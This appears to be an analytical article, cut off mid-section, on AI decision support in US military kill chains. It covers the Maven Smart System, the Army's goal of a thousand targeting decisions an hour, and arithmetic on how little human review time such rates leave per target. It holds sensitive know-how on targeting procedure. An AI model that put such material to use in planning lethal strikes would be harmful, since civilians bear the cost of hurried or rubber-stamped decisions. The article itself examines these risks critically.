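# Targeting throughput goals and time per decision in AI-enabled kill chains

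## What is a kill chain, and what counts as a targeting decision?

A kill chain is the series of steps by which an armed force finds a target, decides to attack it, attacks it and assesses the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* colloquially uses "kill chain" for six steps: find, fix (identify the potential target and locate it precisely), track, target (choose how to attack it and get permission), engage and assess. Software, some of it AI-based, now does much of the searching and sorting in these steps and passes information from one to the next.

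A targeting decision is a choice to accept, reject or pass on a proposed target at any step of the chain. An analyst makes one by confirming that a shape in a satellite image is a missile launcher, and a general makes another by approving the attack on it. One strike therefore rests on several targeting decisions, and many targeting decisions lead to no strike. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a goal of "1,000 tactical decisions an hour" for a commander. That figure appears to count choices, and the number of strikes that follow could be far smaller.

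### One target, step by step

Suppose an intelligence service suspects that a warehouse holds missiles. In the United States, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine for services fighting together, sets out the next steps. Commanders are to follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise.

The first step is detection, when a drone, a satellite or an intercepted call draws an analyst's attention to a building. Identification is harder, because the analyst has to establish what the building is used for as well as what it looks like. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that analysts usually can't observe a target's function directly, and that working it out can involve speculation and a good deal of inference. For example, a photograph may show trucks at a loading bay, but the analyst has to infer that the crates hold missiles.

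The warehouse is nominated twice. First, an analyst proposes developing it as a target and opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal material on it. Once the folder meets a set standard, staff add the warehouse to a list of candidate targets. After it passes its checks, the commander of the air, land or sea forces, or another headquarters with an interest in it, nominates it for attack in a particular period.

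American doctrine divides the checks made between the two nominations into vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies check whether the folder correctly describes the warehouse and its function. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this step optional. A commander requests it when the risk of a mistaken description is high or when civilians may also use the site, on the reasoning that vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky cases. The agencies' findings do not bind the commander. In validation, a board checks that attacking the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the rules of engagement and the law of war, which requires attackers to verify that a target is a military one. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some limit applies, such as a ban on a certain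 weapon. Hospitals, schools and embassies belong on a separate no-strike list, which staff are supposed to update continuously.

Military lawyers advise throughout the process but do not make the decision. Trained and certified staff estimate the likely civilian harm, which is called the collateral damage estimate. They do this alongside the choice of weapon because the danger to nearby civilians depends on the weapon used. Specialists called weaponeers work out which munition, and how many, would produce the damage the commander wants, and each weapon type they propose needs its own estimate. Doctrine forbids treating the resulting casualty figure as the sole basis for the decision. If the expected harm is above a set threshold, the case must go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

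At least for planned attacks, approval usually covers a list of targets. Staff rank the nominated targets by priority, often listing more than the available aircraft can reach, and the joint force commander accepts, rejects or amends the whole list. A reviewer, meaning any person who must approve a target before a strike, may therefore consider targets one at a time or many at once. The commander may spend very few minutes on each target even when analysts have spent days on its folder.

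Planners then turn the approved list into orders, a squadron plans its mission, and the crew carries out the strike. During execution, staff are supposed to check that the target still serves the objectives and that they have its location right. If much time has passed since validation, the intelligence agencies should have the chance to raise concerns again. Re-vetting means using current information to check again that a listed target is still a lawful military one. After the strike, intelligence and operations staff assess the damage and may recommend a second attack.

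### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The warehouse is a case of deliberate targeting because staff know of the target early enough to put it on a list and schedule an attack, often days ahead. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up, or become urgent, too late for the current plan. The U.S. Air Force says it is a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles. Planners can schedule an attack on a mobile launcher, and a building can become urgent when someone important enters it.

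The air tasking cycle, in which an American headquarters plans one day of flying over the preceding 72 hours, is the slow reference point. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, staff turn the commander's guidance into objectives 72 to 60 hours before the flying day begins. They develop and rank targets 60 to 36 hours before, match them to weapons, aircraft and crews 48 to 18 hours before, and write the order 18 to 12 hours before. A cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets. Even when everything works, three or four days pass between the guidance and the strike.

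Much of that time is spent on coordination. Each attack may need escorts, jamming aircraft, tankers, radio frequencies and call signs, and changing one mission disturbs others. Staff have often kept the target list in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different headquarters, so even in a slow process, an officer may be working from a version that still includes a building colleagues have since moved to the no-strike list. One of the study's two authors watched General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, lose patience at waiting days to hit a couple of dozen targets. His staff already had them on file, but they had only just become priorities.

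Dynamic targeting can take minutes. The questions are the same as for the warehouse, but one team in the operations centre has to answer them while the target is still there. The team checks the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law, estimates civilian harm, picks a weapon and gets approval. It saves time by doing these things in parallel, keeping aircraft on call, and having the authority to approve strikes delegated to it in advance. The team may also know less about the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standard of rigour to both kinds of targeting, but accept that staff may not describe a dynamic target in as much detail before the strike. Commanders hold back only a few aircraft for dynamic targeting, which limits the number of targets it can handle, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that it can absorb dozens of extra targets at short notice.

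### What the Maven Smart System automates

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes targets or options while a person formally decides. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how the system works, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

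Maven starts by putting data feeds on one map. These can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. The US command for the Middle East drew on 179 separate sources in 2024, according to a count by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Computer-vision models, which are programs trained to recognise objects in images, search the video and satellite pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, which covers one Army corps's use of a Maven detection tool, presents the tool as a way to save image analysts time, not replace them.

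The user can go straight from a box to choosing a weapon. Maven proposes and ranks aircraft, launchers or other units that could make the strike, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the attack in the same interface and watches the result on the sensor feeds. In the Army's version, once a person has approved, the software sends the target data and the fire order directly to the artillery unit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

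Users can also question language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in ordinary English, have them work through uploaded documents, or set up assistants that draw on a headquarters' own data. A former chief technology officer for Maven told Manson that these models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. Used this way, the software goes beyond spotting objects, towards suggesting what they mean.

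Maven mostly takes over collecting and transferring data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it. This is the recollection of one person with a stake in the project, but it fits the picture of spreadsheets and printouts. People still confirm labels, choose among the options and give approval. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also expect experienced officers to keep doing the detailed matching of weapons to targets in air operations, because they doubt that software will do it reliably.

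The checks in the middle of the kill chain are easy to overlook. General John Cogbill of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps described an early exercise as taking in data, running AI on it to identify potential targets, and passing those digitally to a shooter (MeriTalk, 2024). The Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, follow a similar path from detection to weapon to strike order. Validation, legal advice and the collateral damage estimate still belong between detection and the order, and people need time to do them. CSIS asserts that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour or judgment, but the evidence it cites measures how few staff a targeting cell needs, not how many mistakes the cell makes. Although a person formally makes each decision, the software has by then determined which objects are marked, which launcher is first on the list, and what evidence appears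 on the first screen.

### Three clocks

Claims about the speed of targeting can refer to any of three quantities, and reports often switch between them. Time per decision is how long a person spends on one target at one step. End-to-end time is how long a target takes to pass through the whole kill chain, including waiting time. Throughput is the number of targets or targeting decisions a staff handles in a given period.

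Throughput can rise without changing the time spent on each decision or the time a target takes to reach a strike. In an invented example, ten analysts confirm or reject computer detections and spend six minutes on each, so together they review 100 an hour. Each target they confirm takes three days to reach a strike. The army then adds ten more analysts, the supply of detections doubles, and the later stages add enough people to keep up. Throughput rises to 200 detections an hour, but analysts still spend six minutes on each one, and each confirmed target still takes three days to reach a strike.

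In the air tasking cycle, each daily order takes about three days to prepare, yet a new one takes effect every day because a headquarters usually works on around five at once, with one or more past orders being assessed, one being carried out and three at different stages of planning. A rate of hundreds of targets a day could therefore reflect days of work on each target or almost none, so a throughput figure alone does not show how carefully anyone examined them.

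Some official statements are also ambiguous about which steps AI speeds up. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that AI tools can turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", adding that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. If he meant collecting records, end-to-end time falls, but an analyst may spend as long as before on the judgment. If he meant the judgment as well, the analyst has seconds to find a mistake.

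Very short decision times raise the worry that a person's approval adds nothing. Discussions of this worry often refer to automation bias and rubber-stamping. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of these systems, count it among their risks, along with a variant in which officers check less because they assume the software has already cross-checked everything. Rubber-stamping is routinely approving proposals without a check that could lead to rejection. Unlike automation bias, which is a habit of mind, it is a way of working and can happen without a computer, as when a headquarters rubber-stamps the proposals of its own human analysts.

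*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, follows one targeting decision. Software scores a man seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force, which is just enough for the system to class him as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, some of it machine-translated from a dialect the analyst does not speak. With time running out, the analyst skips the rest and confirms the score, and the commanders above quickly sign off. Because the story is fictional, it is not evidence of how often this happens. In a count of targeting decisions, though, the analyst's confirmation would be one decision, the same as a confirmation that followed a day's work.

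## Where did the goal of a thousand decisions an hour come from?

The goal comes from the U.S. Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, that commands four divisions and must be ready to deploy anywhere in the world at short notice. In 2020 its commander, General Michael Kurilla, told his staff he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled corps". Brigadier General John Cogbill, who joined the corps as deputy commander in 2024, recounted the order in a speech that August and said Kurilla thought of the work as "innovation out of necessity" (MeriTalk, 2024). The Army was adopting longer-range sensors and needed to find and attack targets at the distances those sensors could see.

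### From an inflatable tank to a thousand decisions

The corps pursued this through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises it held about every three months. In the first, in December 2020, an algorithm picked out an inflatable tank in commercial satellite pictures of the base, and the corps sent its position to a Marine missile unit, which hit it. Army Times reported Cogbill's timings for passing the target, which fell from 743 minutes (more than twelve hours) in 2020 to under one minute by 2024. Both timings come from exercises and measure how long it takes to pass one target from the people who find it to the people who fire. They don't show how many targets a staff can handle in an hour.

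The timings may also leave out the slowest step, which is getting permission to strike. In January 2023 the corps and the US command for the Middle East held a larger exercise, in which an artillery brigade fired live rounds in Nevada and a B-52 dropped live bombs in North Carolina. In an account for the U.S. Field Artillery Association, Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer at the corps, lists among the exercise's successes completing the approval procedure for sensitive targets within two hours. That procedure sends the hardest cases to the most senior leaders. Two hours is quick compared with a three-day air tasking cycle, but a commander who knows that sending the coordinates takes a minute still knows little about how long permission will take.

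The project may have set its goal as a rate because of how Kurilla managed it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reconstructs the project from interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors. The Army at first made a military intelligence brigade its point of contact for Project Maven. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven from the Pentagon, wanted the software closer to the people who fire, and he found allies in Kurilla and in Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the artillery officer in charge of AI at the corps. Kurilla judged the two colonels by how efficiently the corps handled targets rather than by whether the software reached its development milestones. Engineers from the software companies sat beside the soldiers, revised the product over a 90-day cycle and saw at the next exercise whether it worked. Kurilla's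 approach gave the colonels freedom to change direction, and it probably also made efficiency the measure that everyone watched.

By 2023 the corps was running another quarterly series, called "1,000 Decisions an hour". Chabrier-Montijo describes the June 2023 session as a check on whether the corps's data were ready for war. The organisers gave analysts thousands of computer detections from the Middle East, the Pacific and Europe, deliberately more than was comfortable. The Army Research Laboratory and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and runs part of Maven, then collected the results to improve the detection models.

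Chabrier-Montijo does not report how many decisions the analysts made in an hour, how long they spent on each, or how many they got right. He also does not define a decision, but most of the thousand were probably analysts' choices to accept or reject what the model had marked in an image.

### The military case for the rate

The people who built Maven had a war with China in mind. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson tells a former Pentagon official that the Pentagon had spent years fighting opponents it considered unsophisticated. It now had to think about one with satellites and enough air defence to deny American aircraft control of the sky. Bob Work, the deputy defence secretary who approved the project, wanted automation that would let American forces act faster than such an opponent could think.

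Many of the targets the corps wanted the software to find can move, and Chabrier-Montijo's examples are vehicles that carry and launch missiles, towed guns, radars and ships. A launcher can fire and drive away, making its detection useless within minutes, so a target list that takes three days to prepare is little help. An army with hundreds of launchers also produces more detections than a small team can examine by hand. Someone has to decide quickly which detections are real and which of those matter most, because the corps will never have enough missiles for all of them. A high rate of decisions can therefore be seen partly as a way to choose better targets. A staff that can review a thousand candidates can pick the best thirty for its few weapons more reliably than a staff that can review only fifty.

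General Chris Donahue succeeded Kurilla at the corps and later commanded its support for Ukraine. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, quotes him as telling her, "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this."

Brigadier General Steven Carpenter, who leads the Army's Multidomain Command Europe, gave the clearest recent statement of a comparable goal in early 2026. He said that his forces must be able to intercept between 600 and 1,200 missiles and attack drones every 24 hours, a number he based on the scale of attacks in Ukraine. In the same period they must also "develop, maintain custody, and pass" at least 1,500 targets. Military Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* explains custody as following a target continuously from detection to strike, so that nobody loses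 it or confuses it with something else as the data move between headquarters. Carpenter meant the 1,500 to exceed what the enemy could do.

Carpenter's goal of 1,500 targets a day averages about 63 an hour, but it is not necessarily less ambitious than a thousand decisions an hour. He counts only targets that have made it through development and reached a firing unit, and each may rest on dozens of decisions.

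Earlier American goals concerned the time from finding a target to destroying it. In 2000 General John Jumper, then head of the U.S. Air Force's Air Combat Command, wanted to destroy newly discovered targets within "single-digit minutes", as quoted in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. An air force can meet such a goal with one aircraft circling over one target. A throughput goal also requires staff to keep working at speed when a thousand candidate targets arrive together.

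In their conversation, Bateman and Manson each raise a doubt about the case. Bateman recalls that in past wars the Pentagon took body counts and similar numbers as evidence that it was winning. Manson agrees that hitting targets quickly is a tactical gain, but she points to Russia, which invaded Ukraine without properly assessing Ukrainians' will to fight. Faster targeting would not have corrected that mistake.

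The other doubt is whether the goal suits every place. Officials have argued to Manson that in a war over Taiwan, a commander could declare a stretch of sea hostile and give merchant ships time to leave, so an algorithm would only need to detect that something was there. They were defending autonomous weapons, but the same reasoning supports quick human decisions, since an analyst who wrongly accepts a blip in a cleared sea is less likely to kill a civilian. The reasoning fails in a city, where most of the vehicles and buildings are civilian. The case for a thousand decisions an hour is therefore strongest at sea or against an army in open country, but the Army's published statements of the goal do not limit it to such places.

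### What counts as one of the thousand

Probasco writes in a single sentence that Army leaders "hope" to use the Maven Smart System to meet a new vision in which firing units make "one thousand high-quality decisions" in one hour. She describes these decisions as "choosing and dismissing targets".

Dismissals count toward the goal, so a staff that reviewed a thousand detections in an hour and rejected 990 would meet it. The decisions are also supposed to be high-quality, although Probasco does not say what that means or who would check. The goal's wording uses the plural "firing units", so ten teams that each made a hundred decisions in an hour would meet it together. In principle, a single officer who made all thousand would also meet it, but would have far less time for each target.

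The commander makes some of the judgments beforehand, which is part of how staff could vet targets at that pace. Chabrier-Montijo says that once detections appear on the shared map, intelligence and artillery staff check them against three documents the commander has already approved. The high-payoff target list names the kinds of target whose loss would hurt the enemy most. The target selection standards specify how accurate and recent the information must be. The attack guidance matrix specifies which kinds of target to attack, when and with what. An analyst with a detection of a missile launcher can then check whether it meets the standard without having to work out from scratch whether launchers are worth attacking.

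Checking targets against written standards is ordinary artillery practice and older than AI. It works well as long as the standards cover the right questions. To take an invented example, if they require a clear image less than ten minutes old, an analyst can check that in a few seconds. They may not cover whether a family has parked its car beside the launcher, which takes longer to check.

The goal was still an aspiration in May 2025, almost two years after the exercise named after it. That month Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of NGA, told a conference that Army leaders "are trying" to meet it. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) quotes him describing the vision in almost the same words that Probasco had used nine months before. No public account since then appears to show a unit making a thousand such decisions in an hour, though the Army may have classified results.

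### How decisions turned into targets

The wording began to shift within weeks of Probasco's study. Army Times quoted the study as setting a commander the goal of "1,000 tactical decisions an hour," but that phrase does not appear in the study and may come from material that accompanied it. The phrase changes the goal considerably by replacing "high-quality" with "tactical" and the firing units with one commander. The headline, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour*, also replaced decisions with targets, though "probe" still suggests looking rather than shooting.

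Vision of Humanity kept the word "decisions" and divided an hour by a thousand to get one decision every 3.6 seconds. That figure is correct only if one person makes all the decisions in sequence. Army Times' reference to a commander implies this, but Probasco's reference to units does not.

Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* presents the goal as a current capability rather than a hope. It describes the system already in service as able to "nominate up to 1,000 targets for strikes per hour". In this version the software does the nominating, and the count no longer includes dismissed targets, because every nominated target is a candidate for attack.

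None of the military sources claims a thousand strikes an hour, which would mean 24,000 a day. Even in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran, American forces reported striking about 1,000 targets.

### Twenty people against two thousand

Probasco writes that the corps's earlier success made the goal of a thousand decisions an hour thinkable. Using Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. A time-critical cell deals with targets that will soon move or disappear, and Probasco describes the 2003 cell as widely regarded as the most efficient in American military history.

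The comparison is between an exercise and a war. In 2003 the staff directed attacks on a live enemy in a country full of civilians, with aircraft that could break down and reports that could contradict each other. The 20 people at Fort Bragg worked on practice targets, although some of the weapons were real. Practice targets are not hidden in civilian buildings such as schools, and the person who set up the exercise knows afterwards which detections were right.

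Probasco also does not say whether the small cell matched the large one's "performance" in targets per day, minutes per target, or something else. She leaves out how many targets each cell handled, how many of the 20-person cell's detections were wrong, how many of those errors got through, and whether that cell estimated civilian harm. Some of these omissions are deliberate, because she writes that it would be inappropriate to publish details of an operational system. The corps shared Maven data with her team, so she may know more than she could publish.

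The headcounts may not cover the same jobs either. The 2,000 could include intelligence analysts, planners and clerks whose work a modern cell gets from elsewhere. At least 21 companies supported the 20 soldiers, and their engineers built and retrained the algorithms and in some cases sat in the room. The gain is still real, since Maven plainly removes much of the searching and copying. The right measure would be person-time per target, counting everyone who works on the target, but nobody has published that for either cell.

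Later sources repeat the comparison more confidently but add no evidence. Whitworth said in 2025 that the 20 people could "match and even exceed" the old cell. CSIS repeated Probasco's passage in 2026 and wrote that performance had since improved dramatically "by all accounts", but gave no figure. The 2026 study that Probasco co-wrote for CSET, her Georgetown centre, opens by presenting the comparison as already demonstrated. Tech Brew applied it to the war on Iran, writing that AI "apparently" brought the number of people down to about 20. That figure came from an exercise in North Carolina and is not evidence of how many people worked on targets in Iran.

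### How often the detections were right

Error rates would help to fill the largest gap in the comparison, and journalists have reported a few. When the Maven team sent its first algorithms to Somalia in 2017, special operators found them useless and disconnected them. Manson explained part of the trouble in an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The software judged every frame of a video separately, so an object might count as a person in one frame and as nothing in the next, and the markers flickered on the screen. Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports that more than half of the tool's detections were wrong even after the operators had begun to find it helpful.

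The most often quoted figures date from 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. Its training pictures disproportionately showed deserts, and it was less accurate in other landscapes.

Sixty per cent could mean that four in ten of the software's labels were wrong, that it missed four in ten of the objects in the pictures, or some mixture of the two. If four in ten labels were wrong, staff reviewing a thousand an hour would have to reject about 400 of them to make every decision correctly, and an analyst who accepted everything would pass on about 400 mistakes. If the software mostly missed objects, the analysts' decisions would be easier, but they would never see many of the launchers.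 The analysts were wrong about one time in six on the same test, so their checks would not have been perfect either.

Soldiers noticed some of the failures themselves. Probasco's interviewees told her that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and that the developers quickly improved it when the soldiers complained. At other times, operators switched algorithms off when they saw the accuracy fall. These checks worked, but they depend on people having time to notice a problem.

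The evidence since then is mostly testimony. Cogbill said in 2024 that the corps tested its algorithms every 90 days against a baseline going back to 2020 and that they improved every time, but he gave no numbers. In *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an article from DVIDS, the Pentagon's own media service, Sergeant Major David Huntington of the Army's V Corps credits Maven with speeding up decisions and improving their quality. Computer vision has improved generally, and Maven's very likely has too. The 60 per cent figure is best treated as a past result, and no newer accuracy rate for the system appears to be public.

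### Targets a day

*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an extract from Manson's book, gives daily figures for the whole American targeting system. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that the United States had gone from being able to hit under 100 targets a day to 1,000 with the help of computer vision, and then to 5,000 once Maven included language models. Averaged over 24 hours, 1,000 a day is about 42 an hour and 5,000 is about 208.

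This is a capacity claim by one anonymous official, and the sources that repeat it describe it differently. Manson writes of being able to "hit" the targets. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which draws on an interview with her, describes a system able to "process" 1,000 and then 5,000. CSIS presents the same figures as a tenfold and then a fivefold increase in targeting speed. But a force that can process 5,000 targets a day may have missiles and aircraft for only a tenth of them, and a fivefold rise in throughput doesn't necessarily mean that any single target is processed faster.

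The starting figure of "under a hundred" is also puzzling, because the air tasking cycle, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe it, routinely covered hundreds of targets a day before Maven. The figure may refer to new targets that analysts could find and develop in a day, or to one part of the process, but the official's words, as Manson reports them, don't make this clear. If the baseline is too low, the tenfold gain is overstated.

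Records of actual output are rare, and the best comes from Ukraine. From the spring of 2022, the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian equipment and pass its location to the Ukrainians. The Americans called these locations "points of interest" because "target" might have suggested that the United States was itself fighting Russia. Kraus, following Manson's book, reports that they passed on 70 on some days and a record of 267 in one day. That record averages 11 an hour, though the work presumably came in bursts. Manson says that at times only seconds passed between the Americans detecting something and the Ukrainians acting against it.

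The wartime figure is far below the capacity claims that came later. The gap doesn't refute those claims, because the algorithms of early 2022 had trouble with snow and with tanks, and the Americans were passing information to another army instead of running their own campaign. Still, 267 is a count of work a corps did, while 5,000 is an estimate of work the whole military could do.

| Figure | What it counts | Kind of figure | Average per hour |
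|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | US Army goal (Probasco) | 1,000 |
| 1,500 in 24 hours | Targets to develop, keep track of and pass on | US Army goal for Europe (Military Times) | 63 |
| Under 100 a day | Targets the US could hit before computer vision | Anonymous official's capacity claim (Manson) | Under 5 |
| 1,000 a day | Targets the US could hit with computer vision | Anonymous official's capacity claim (Manson) | 42 |
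| 5,000 a day | Targets the US could hit with language models added | Anonymous official's capacity claim (Manson) | 208 |
| 267 in one day | Points of interest for Ukraine, the corps's record | Journalist's account of output (Kraus) | 11 |

Only the hourly goal includes rejections, so a staff could meet it without sending any targets forward. The Army has not published what share of the thousand it expects soldiers to reject. One officer who used the system described his part in it to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

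## How much human time does a given rate leave for each target?

Working out the time behind a rate takes two more numbers: how many people review the targets, and what share of each hour they spend reviewing. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

Person-seconds per target = 3,600 × people × share of time spent reviewing ÷ targets per hour

The result is the person-time per target, where "targets" means every item the staff look at, including those they dismiss. Dividing this time by the number of successive checks gives the average time per decision. The Army has published its goal of 1,000 decisions an hour but not the other numbers, so any worked example has to assume them.

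If the thousand are separate items and every reviewer works the whole hour without a pause, one reviewer has 3.6 seconds for each item. Twenty people, the size of the XVIII Airborne Corps's exercise cell, have 72 person-seconds for each item. If we also assume that each item has to pass four successive checks, each check gets 18 person-seconds.

The goal counts decisions, so four checks on one item might count as four decisions. A thousand decisions would then cover only 250 items, and the same twenty people would have 72 seconds for each decision. The Army has published nothing that settles whether this more generous reading is right.

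The assumption of an unbroken hour is too generous. If reviewers spend half their time on calls, handovers and waiting for a file, 72 person-seconds become 36 and each of the four checks gets nine seconds. A sensible commander also wouldn't want reviewers to spend 100 per cent of their time on checks. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) describes a system for assigning surveillance tasks to operators that deliberately includes idle time, because people respond more slowly when they are busy nearly all the time or hardly at all.

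Splitting the time among several people also reduces the total time for judgment. If each reviewer needs ten seconds to open an item and see what it is, one person with 72 seconds has 62 left for judgment. Four people who split the same 72 seconds evenly have 8 left each, or 32 in total.

### Fewer people or more targets

The 2003 time-critical targeting cell had a staff of 2,000. At a thousand items an hour, that many people would have two person-hours for each item. The table applies the formula to this and other staff sizes, and to the daily figures that GZERO Media took from Katrina Manson. It assumes that everyone spends all their time reviewing. The daily columns also assume that the stated number of people are at work around the clock, which would take about three shifts.

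| People reviewing | 1,000 an hour (US Army goal) | 5,000 a day (official's capacity claim) | 1,000 a day (official's capacity claim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 seconds | 17 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 72 seconds | 5.8 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 200 | 12 minutes | 58 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| 2,000 | 2 hours | 9.6 hours | 48 hours |

The formula can also be rearranged to give the number of staff a commander needs. Spending 10 person-minutes on each of 1,000 items an hour takes 167 people who do nothing else, or 333 who spend half their time on it.

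Cutting staff from 2,000 people to 20 divides the human time available per target by 100. If we assume the 2003 cell handled 100 targets an hour, raising the rate to 1,000 divides that time by another 10. On that assumption, the staff cut reduces human time per target far more than the faster rate does.

Less human time need not mean less scrutiny, because people used to spend much of that time on work that software can now do. Drew Cukor's recollection that analysts spent only 3 per cent of their time on analysis allows a rough test. If that figure applies to the 2003 cell, its staff spent 216 seconds of the two hours per item on analysis. Twenty people who do nothing but analyse have 72 seconds per item, a third as much. They would match the old cell's analysis time only if its staff had spent 1 per cent of their time on analysis.

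A different staffing figure reverses the result. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site relaying an investigation by The Economist, reports that Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, by then retired, described a classified study on a podcast. He said Maven let a staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower. A tenth of 2,000 is 200 people, who would have 12 minutes for each item, more than three times the 216 seconds. But O'Callaghan led Maven's development at the corps, and outsiders can't check the study. Planning a whole operation also differs from chasing targets that are about to move. Still, whether Maven leaves more or less time for judgment depends heavily on which staffing figure is more accurate.

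These sums also assume that nobody has to check or repair what the software does. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical study of office work in general, shows that AI can relieve an overloaded team only if reviewing its output and fixing the errors that slip through together take less human time than doing the task by hand. In the paper's example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking the draft, but in 15 per cent of cases a missed error comes back and takes more than two hours to fix. The average is 51 minutes, so AI saves nine minutes per task rather than thirty. A mistaken strike doesn't create extra work for the reviewer in this way, so a headquarters that counted only its own staff's hours would find the software more efficient than it is.

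### What the average hides

A sensible staff would not give every item the same 72 seconds. If 900 of the 1,000 items are easy to dismiss, at four seconds each, dismissing them takes one person-hour. A staff of twenty then has 19 person-hours left for the other 100 items, which is 11.4 person-minutes per item, or just under three minutes for each of four checks. A staff that processes 1,000 items an hour can therefore still look closely at every target it passes on.

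The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If the staff keep 500 items instead of 100, each gets 2.3 minutes. If a dismissal takes a minute instead of four seconds, the 900 dismissals take fifteen of the twenty hours and each remaining item gets three minutes.

A minute per decision is plausible. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports how long people took to decide which of 1,131 research records were relevant to a topic, a task with no lives at stake. One reviewer working alone took 1.04 minutes per record, or 57.7 records an hour. A team took 1.44 minutes of person-time per record, so sharing the work increased the total time. Checking that a yellow box surrounds a lorry and not a launcher is probably quicker than judging a research record, but a minute may be too short if the item comes with intercepts and reports.

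In theory, an operator can make more correct decisions by dividing time unequally between tasks. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (Srivastava, Carli and colleagues, 2010) models an operator with a fixed amount of time and a set of identical tasks, such as checking camera feeds for some feature. It assumes that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, improving little in the first few seconds, a lot in the next few, and less and less after that. It proves that the operator gets the most decisions right by giving equal time to some of the tasks and none to the rest.

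In a hypothetical case, a reviewer has 60 seconds for ten items. If six seconds on an item gives a 10 per cent chance of a right decision and twelve seconds gives 60 per cent, dividing the time equally among all ten yields an average of one right decision, while spending it all on five yields an average of three. If accuracy doesn't follow an S-curve and the first seconds on each item improve it most, dividing the time equally works best.

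The proof assumes that a correct decision earns one point, a wrong one carries no penalty, and all items are interchangeable. These assumptions don't hold in targeting, where a wrong approval can kill people and it matters a great deal which items get no time. Unreviewed items also have to count as rejected, because if they go forward by default, the same policy produces strikes that no one has reviewed.

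### Who does the sorting

Software has usually sorted the material before anyone starts counting the time spent on each item. Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. No staff can repeat that search, so the thousand items on the screen are only those the software selected. If it missed a launcher, spending more time on each item will not reveal it.

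The danger to civilians comes more from what the software includes. In the example with 900 quick dismissals, the hasty decisions are all refusals, and every target that goes forward gets the longer look. A wrong refusal made in four seconds may leave an enemy launcher in action, which can get people on the reviewer's own side killed, but it does not cause a strike on a house.

A headquarters could also reverse the sort, letting reviewers pass high-scoring items quickly and save their time for doubtful ones. The arithmetic would be the same, with 900 items at four seconds and 100 at 11.4 minutes, so the 72-second average would not show which arrangement was in use. But 900 targets would now go forward after a glance, and reviewers would have the least time to catch the software's confident mistakes.

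### When targets have to wait

Detections also come in bursts, and reviewers take longer over some than others, so a queue forms even when the reviewers are fast enough on average.

Take one reviewer who can check 60 items an hour, or one a minute. That rate is an assumption, though close to the measured rate for research records. Suppose 50 items an hour arrive at random moments, which is the load on each of twenty people who share out 1,000 items and check each item once. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines:

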